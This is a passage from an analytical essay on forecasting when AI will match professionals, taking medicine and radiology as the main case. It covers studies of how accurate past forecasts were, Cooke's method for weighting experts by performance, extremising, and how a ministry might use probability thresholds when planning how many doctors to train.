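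Fye and colleagues also found that expert forecasts predicted the most events that came true, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. This fits the AI record fairly well. Hinton was right that software would read scans but wrong about the timing of what followed, and the ForecastBench trend line was accurate to within four months, while most of the LEAP panel was probably off by years. However, experts may predict more events correctly simply because they choose safer ones.

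Other studies disagree about how fast accuracy fades, largely because they judge success differently.

- Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate 100 forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. The panel judged fewer than half good and timely. Kott and Perconti put the success rate at about 80% for computers and communications and below 50% in every other field.
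- Researchers who scored 18 predictions about mental health care after 30 years found 13 right, or 72%. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20.
- A forecasting project that dated the point when 30% of its potential users would have adopted a technology reported typical errors of only one to three years at a ten-year distance. It apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when adoption had reached 30%.

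Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, avoided several of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, had asked specialists and other educated forecasters for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. They forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. By 2022 the answers were known. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" forecaster assigns every country a probability equal to the share of countries that actually changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

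| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear powers: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear powers: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but they kept some accuracy even at 25 years. Over that period, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare weapons and 9% to those that did not. On borders, the forecasters' lead over the base rate shrank from 0.04 at ten years to 0.02 at 25 years, and specialists did no better than the others at any time horizon. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that nuclear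 weapons are so technical that even a well-informed outsider can miss important facts.

The samples were small, with only 15 participants who counted as nuclear specialists and only three countries that changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving events to give forecasters a fair chance. AI has moved quickly, so forecasting it is probably harder. The 2016 ESPAI respondents could not tell after ten years which tasks would come first.

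The same paper describes an error that may help to explain late dates. People tend to underestimate how fast a yearly chance adds up. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens within T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has a 64% chance of happening within 20 years. Someone who believes the yearly figure but puts the 20-year chance at only 20% or 30% will seem to expect the event much later than they do. This could be one reason why ESPAI respondents who gave chances for set years implied later dates than those who gave years for set chances, although nobody has tested it.

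### Will people and institutions keep setting the pace?

This research all comes from a world where people did the inventing and decided what to adopt. The early and late errors may not continue if that changes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research group based on the view that it mostly won't. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and think it will transform society, but they argue that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how soon that happens.

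Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still needs clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and they want researchers to ask which trials could be shorter or partly simulated. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions as ends in themselves, and give the example of resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

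This explains the forecasts that came too early well, since the executives and Hinton left out most of the steps that follow invention. The 2025 essay had already argued that adoption trails invention by decades in high-stakes uses. But the argument gives no dates, so nobody can score it as a forecast, and it was not meant to explain why test scores beat expectations.

The main reply is that AI could remove the human limit by improving itself, a process now called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as would earlier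 have taken two years. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the work, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio is sceptical, noting that Anthropic paid for the report, withheld the evidence METR found most useful and was about to sell shares to the public.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) makes the boldest version of the reply. If AI can learn anything a person can do, including managing other AI systems, it can also take over the tasks in between that Narayanan expects people to keep. A company would only need to pay people to let it record them at work and train AI on the recordings. The argument is about what is eventually possible, and theahura doesn't predict when it would happen. Recordings of ordinary work would also contain few of the rare cases that cause the most harm.

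Narayanan accepts part of the reply. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the link between past and future. He doubts that any single laboratory achievement will break that link. Kapoor and colleagues found that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written in an open-ended research test, but Narayanan sets that result aside because AI might soon overcome such weaknesses. He relies instead on the claim that individual researchers have become more productive while collective scientific progress has slowed. He thinks that if everyone uses similar models, ideas will become more alike and the slowdown could get worse.

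Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes a position between the two. He expects a year or more of rapid progress as AI makes research easier, but no runaway acceleration.

For high-stakes work, the dispute matters most for test parity, because faster research would raise test scores directly. It could shorten the time needed to gather evidence from real patients much less. Researchers testing a more capable system would still have to wait two years to learn which women develop cancer after a clear mammogram, unless regulators accept simulated evidence instead. AI matched the average radiologist on a mammogram test in 2019, but the final results of the Swedish trial came seven years later, in 2026, and a radiologist still read every scan. Language models passed doctors on written cases in about 2024, so another seven-year gap would end in about 2031. If AI reaches field parity on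 whole cases well before then, that would be evidence against Kapoor and colleagues.

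## Combining experts and deciding how much weight to give them

A health ministry that asks twenty radiologists when AI will match them may get twenty dates spread over half a century. Procedures such as Delphi and IDEA let the experts revise their dates, but someone still has to combine them into one forecast. The simplest formulas give every expert equal weight, while Cooke's method tests the experts first and gives more weight to those who do well.

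### Averages, medians and extremising

Equal weighting takes the average of the experts' probabilities, as ESPAI does. If the most confident of three radiologists moves from 80% to 99%, the average rises by about six points and the median doesn't change. The median therefore limits the influence of a reckless expert, but also of one who has seen an unreleased system, and the ministry usually can't tell which of the two it has.

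Averaging experts' date ranges can give a misleading forecast. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AI will reach a threshold between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure it will happen between 2050 and 2060. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2039 to 2046, years that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probability curves gives a forecast that runs from 2028 to 2060 with little probability in the middle, which correctly shows how the experts disagree.

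Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging experts' ranges a common and rather severe mistake. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged probability curves was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as averaging the curves first.

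Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues defend averaging experts' ranges because averaging their probability curves can produce a forecast that is too wide. But Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that forecasts made by averaging ranges failed a standard test of accuracy in 18 of 33 studies.

Some organisers go a step further and push the average towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremising. If p is the average, the adjusted probability is

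pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where a is a number above 1. The reason for doing this is that experts may hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two doctors both start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds, getting 49 to 9, or 84%. The formula gives the same answer with a = 2.

Extremising improved the forecasts of the Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. It helped less with teams of superforecasters, who had already shared their evidence. Specialists forecasting AI mostly read the same papers and test results, so they resemble the superforecaster teams more than the two doctors. If ten of them say 30% because they all saw the same demonstration fail, extremising the average to 16% counts that failure more than once.

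### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the 1980s, and analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and melting ice sheets. Experts answer seed questions from their own field as well as the questions the organisers care about. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) sets out the formulas.

For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the scale into four ranges. If the expert's percentages are right, the true value should land in the four ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

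**Calibration.** The analyst counts how many true values landed in each range and compares the observed shares, s, with the expected shares, p. The size of the mismatch is the relative information between them:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty range adds zero, and the sum is zero when the shares match exactly. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates 2N × I(s, p). The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds that value. This is roughly the chance that an expert whose percentages were right would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The score is stricter than the everyday meaning of calibration because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the mismatch.

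Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions.

| Range | Expected share | A's count | A's term | B's count | B's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 4 | 0.832 |
| 5% value to median | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Median to 95% value | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 1 | −0.150 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0.044 | 10 | 1.057 |

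Multiplying the sums by 20 gives 0.89 for A and 21.1 for B. The calibration scores are 0.83 for A and 0.0001 for B. B claimed to be 90% sure of each range, but seven of the ten true values fell outside their ranges.

Expert A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would require four and a half answers in a range. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, five above the expert's medians and five below, would score only 0.55, because ranges meant to miss one time in ten should sometimes miss.

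Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers except for four medians. The expert whose four medians were exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. They also show that the chi-square approximation is rough with ten questions, and they recommend at least 15 for a typical study. They advise analysts to treat any score above about 0.05 as good.

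**Information.** An expert could avoid ever being badly wrong by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the whole scale that the four ranges cover, the information score for a question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

and the expert's score is the average over all the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 5, 50 and 95 score zero because they spread the probability evenly. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the score. When a quantity has no natural limits, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values from the panel and the true answer, then extends that span by 10% at each end.

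An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. In the next table, expert C has the 0.39 pattern that Hanea and Nane describe, and the answers shown for each expert have a typical width for that expert.

| Expert | Typical answers | Counts | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
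| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 45, 50, 55 | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0.0002 | 0% |
| C | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |

A and C get about the same weight because C's narrower ranges make up for a lower calibration score. B's ranges are the narrowest, but that doesn't make up for how often B is wrong. The final forecast averages the experts' probability curves using these weights.

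Experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries each expert's score as the cut-off and keeps the one that gives the best combined forecast on the seed questions. The scoring rewards honest answers only if there is some cut-off, and then only over a long run of questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, found that one expert received all the weight in 15 of 33 studies. Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with zero weight usually added nothing that the others had not supplied, and still helps to set the scale.

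Colson and Cooke's main example is a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 seed questions about quantities that government agencies published later, such as the weight of fish caught in 2006. Their calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Equal weighting scored 0.044, while performance weighting, which gave weight to only two specialists, scored 0.928. The medians for the questions of interest were similar under both methods, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider under equal weighting.

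Mark Burgman and colleagues studied six panels and found that experts' rankings of one another reflected years of experience and publications, but not performance. An official therefore probably can't replace the test by asking experts whom they trust.

### Does performance weighting work on new questions?

A forecast whose weights were chosen to do well on the seed questions will do well on them, so its accuracy has to be tested on other questions. Because the questions of interest are seldom answered in time, analysts set the weights using some of the seed questions and test the forecast on the rest.

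In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision researcher Robert Clemen questioned whether the method encourages experts to be honest on each question and whether it does better than equal weighting on new ones. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in five.

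Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that this test is biased against his method. When an analyst removes a question, experts who answered it badly gain weight and those who answered it well lose weight. A later example shows how strong the effect can be. One expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The tosses are equally likely under both forecasts, so the experts get equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining nine tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's forecast, so that expert gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens whichever toss is removed, heads or tails, although the experts are equally good.

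In reply to Clemen's doubt about honesty, Cooke objected to the alternative of scoring each answer separately and adding up the scores. He imagined two forecasters predicting rain on 1,000 days. The first was perfectly calibrated. The second gave chances below 50% on 500 days, all of which were dry, and above 50% on the other 500, all of which had rain. The second gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, which Cooke takes as a fault in question-by-question scoring. But the second forecaster perfectly separated wet days from dry ones, and most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer that forecast. Cooke's reply therefore doesn't resolve the doubt about honesty, though his point about the test on new questions is sound.

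Later studies split the seed questions into one set for calculating the weights and another for testing them.

| Analysis | How it split the questions | Performance weighting ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | Removed one at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | In half, each half predicting the other | 20 of 26 runs |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% for weights, 20% for testing | 26 of 33 studies |
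| Cooke and colleagues | 80% for weights, 20% for testing | 42 of 49 studies |

If the two methods were equally good, a result like 26 of 33 would occur about once in 1,000 tries, and 42 of 49 would be far rarer. The bottom two rows are not independent, because the 49 studies include the 33. Cooke or people who have worked with him produced most of this evidence. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found an advantage when they analyzed 28 of the older studies, but no significant one when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke point to discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

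These studies score each method by calibration multiplied by information, which is the quantity the performance weights are designed to raise. On new questions in the 49 studies, performance weighting was slightly worse calibrated than equal weighting, with average calibration scores of 0.43 and 0.54. It scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower. Narrower but less well-calibrated ranges could be a poor choice for a hospital planner whose worst outcome is a surprise.

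The evidence that experts differ in skill is stronger. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies scored below 0.05 on calibration. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts differed only by luck. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If luck were the only difference, the real panel's average calibration would beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that skill differences were negligible in about a fifth of the panels, where testing the experts would gain little.

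### Seed questions for AI timelines

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions highest when they are in the same subject as the question of interest and about something that hasn't happened yet, and lowest when they are in a neighbouring subject and about the past. General knowledge questions are no substitute, because experts do no better on them than other people and their scores on them don't predict how they will do in their own field. For a forecast about AI in medicine, a suitable set of seed questions would cover each threshold and have answers within about a year.

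| Threshold | Possible seed question |
|---|---|
| Test parity | What will the best AI score on a named diagnostic test be in six months? |
| Field parity | How many cancers per 1,000 women will AI-supported centres report in the next annual screening figures? |
| Independent operation | How many devices will the FDA allow to give a diagnosis without a clinician by the end of next year? |
| Workforce replacement | How many radiologist posts will a named recruitment site list next June? |

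LEAP already includes some questions of the first kind. In its spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. In May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard questions of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI outpaced most panelists' expectations.

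Cooke's formula also works with LEAP's 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. These divide the possible answers to each question into four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert, each range should contain 25% of the true values. Suppose an expert keeps underestimating AI, and the true values for ten questions fall 0, 1, 2 and 7 across the ranges from lowest to highest. The expert's calibration score would be about 0.009, low enough that the expert would lose nearly all weight on most panels.

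That score assumes the ten questions are independent, but AI tends to improve at different tasks together. If the ten questions carried only as much information as three independent ones, the same pattern would score 0.32, which is respectable. Organisers need seed questions from several years and several kinds of AI, and a single survey wave can't supply them.

Weighting also can't correct an error that all the experts share. A weighted average of dates lies between the earliest and the latest, so if every date is too late, the average will be too late whatever the weights. Seed questions can reveal the shared error, and the analyst then has to decide whether to shift the whole forecast.

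The harder problem is whether skill on next year's questions carries over to dates decades away. A good record clearly helps on questions of the same kind. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the ten bots chosen by their record nearly matched the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind them. There is weaker evidence that a good record helps on different kinds of question. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities move together. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views of the long run. Alexander lists how forecasting success decays on unusual questions among the field's unsolved problems.

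Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on people's behaviour. Workforce replacement depends on the choices of hospitals, insurers and patients. Performance weights therefore seem justified for forecasts of AI test scores a year or two ahead, but equal weighting is safer for forecasts that reach into the 2040s. Seed questions are then useful mainly for measuring how overconfident the panel is.

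### The 2050 forecast, worked through

In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected AI to start outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, if that happens this century. The median superforecaster said 2047 and put the chance of it happening this century at 80%.

Forecasts being combined should use the same fixed threshold. The full definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey requires a commercially available system that beats the relevant professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The event counts as having happened when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists. This threshold is close to field parity for most of a job, though panelists would probably judge it largely from tests. It doesn't require anyone to license the system or employ fewer people.

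The definition covers all occupations, so the forecast date is when AI reaches this level in the last of them. A consistent forecaster must therefore expect AI to reach it in a single specialty, such as radiology, by that date or earlier. The forecast is no guide to surgery or driving, which are physical.

The panel's forecast can be compared with a trend. METR has estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019, and nearer every four months since 2024. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. Going from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/3.1) ≈ 9.3 doublings, so AI would complete year-long tasks in mid-2029 at the faster rate and late 2031 at the slower one. Software is easier to test than most professional work, and nine more doublings is a lot to assume. Still, the trend implies a date about two decades before the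 panel's. The panel's median expert didn't expect even eight-hour tasks until 2030, while the trend implies early 2027 at the latest.

Other methods also give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. LEAP's panelists have also revised their forecasts. Over nine months, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now.

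There are two reasons to widen the published range, which runs from 2039 (25% chance) to 2065 (75% chance). First, those years appear to be medians of the experts' separate answers, so they describe a typical expert and leave out much of the disagreement. Second, past forecasts have been wrong. Dividing the time an event actually took by the time forecast gives a ratio that can be used to adjust any forecast date.

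| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematics problem (2024 survey) | 30 years | Under 2 years | Under 0.1 |
| AI matches the best Putnam entrants (2016 survey) | 35 years | Under 11 years | About 0.3 or less |
| The public can use driverless cars (Brin, 2012) | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Robots fold laundry as fast as a shop worker (2016 survey) | 5.5 years | Over 10 years | Over 1.8 |
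| Computers largely replace doctors' reasoning in places (Schwartz, 1970) | 30 years | Over 56 years | Over 1.8 |
| Most Lyft rides are driverless (Zimmer, 2016) | 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 2 |

The median expert forecasts a wait of 24 years, from 2026 to 2050. If the actual wait is between a quarter of that and twice that, or 6 to 48 years, the date falls between 2032 and 2074. The mathematics forecast and Lyft's were both wrong by more than this range allows. The table leaves out forecasts that came true on time, so the range is too wide if such forecasts are common.

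Fye and colleagues' figures offer a rough check on the experts' confidence. Only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were off by no more than 30% of the predicted time to the event. Here, that margin covers 2043 to 2057. Interpolating between the experts' stated years, and allowing for their 20% chance that the event doesn't happen this century, gives that window a probability of about 22%. The comparison suggests that the experts give the middle years too much probability, though the 14% figure is doubtful.

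| Basis | Early date | Middle date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if it happens this century | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, if it happens this century | Not given | 2047 | Not given |
| Software trend, for tasks a year long | 2029 | Not given | 2031 |
| Past errors applied to 2050 | 2032 | Not given | 2074 |

For example, a planner might read "2050" as "between the early 2030s and the 2070s, with about a one in five chance that it doesn't come this century".

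### When a probability is high enough to act on

A forty-year range can still be useful for planning because many decisions don't require a date, only a probability above a certain level. That level depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose a ministry is considering an action that makes sense only if an event happens, and p is the probability of the event. If it acts and the event doesn't happen, it loses C. If it waits and the event does happen, it loses B. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C from acting and p × B from waiting. Acting is better when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

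p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to cut this year's trainee intake in a medical specialty because AI might do the work. A trainee who starts now will qualify in about 2032. The cut would be justified if hospitals need far fewer of these specialists by 2039. If the ministry cuts and that doesn't happen, patients wait longer, and the shortage takes five or six years to fix. If it doesn't cut and that does happen, it has paid to train doctors who must move to other work. If the ministry judges the shortage four times as bad as the surplus, then C = 4 and B = 1, and it should cut only if the probability that hospitals will need far fewer of these specialists by 2039 is above 4/5, or 80%.

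LEAP's median expert in effect gives a 20% chance by 2039 (25% of 80%), far below the 80% threshold. If a second adviser who trusts the software trend says 90%, equal weighting gives 55%, which is still not enough. The ministry would have to put about 86% of the weight on the second adviser for the combined figure to reach the threshold.

Even that treats LEAP's event as equivalent to needing fewer specialists. If the second adviser thinks there is only an even chance that hospitals would cut staff by 2039 after AI reached that level, the 90% falls to 45%, and neither adviser's forecast supports cutting the intake. One specialty could be affected before the rest, which would raise the figures, but they would have to rise a lot to support a cut. The ministry can therefore keep its intake without deciding which adviser is right.

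A different action can have a much lower threshold. Suppose the ministry considers teaching every trainee to supervise AI systems and to do more of the work that AI does badly. If AI stalls, the ministry has wasted some teaching time, so C = 1. If AI advances and the trainees are unprepared, the loss is larger, so B = 4. The threshold is then 20%. LEAP's median expert is at that threshold and the equal-weight forecast is well above it, so the same forecasts justify changing the training but not cutting places.

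AI experts can't supply C and B, which depend on how much harm a shortage does and who bears it. If the ministry thought a surplus as bad as a shortage, the threshold for cutting would be 50%. The equal-weight figure of 55% would be above that threshold, but would no longer be once the ministry allowed for the gap between AI's ability and hospitals' staffing. The ministry should try several values of C and B before relying on the answer.

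The rule also treats the choice as final, but ministries usually set trainee numbers every year. Waiting a year brings new evidence and risks a surplus in only one class, which is another reason not to cut early. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners name in advance the observations that would lead them to reopen a decision. For this specialty, those could be a randomised trial in which AI working alone misses no more disease than doctors, a change to the rules requiring a doctor to sign every report, and a sustained fall in vacancies while the number of patients keeps rising.
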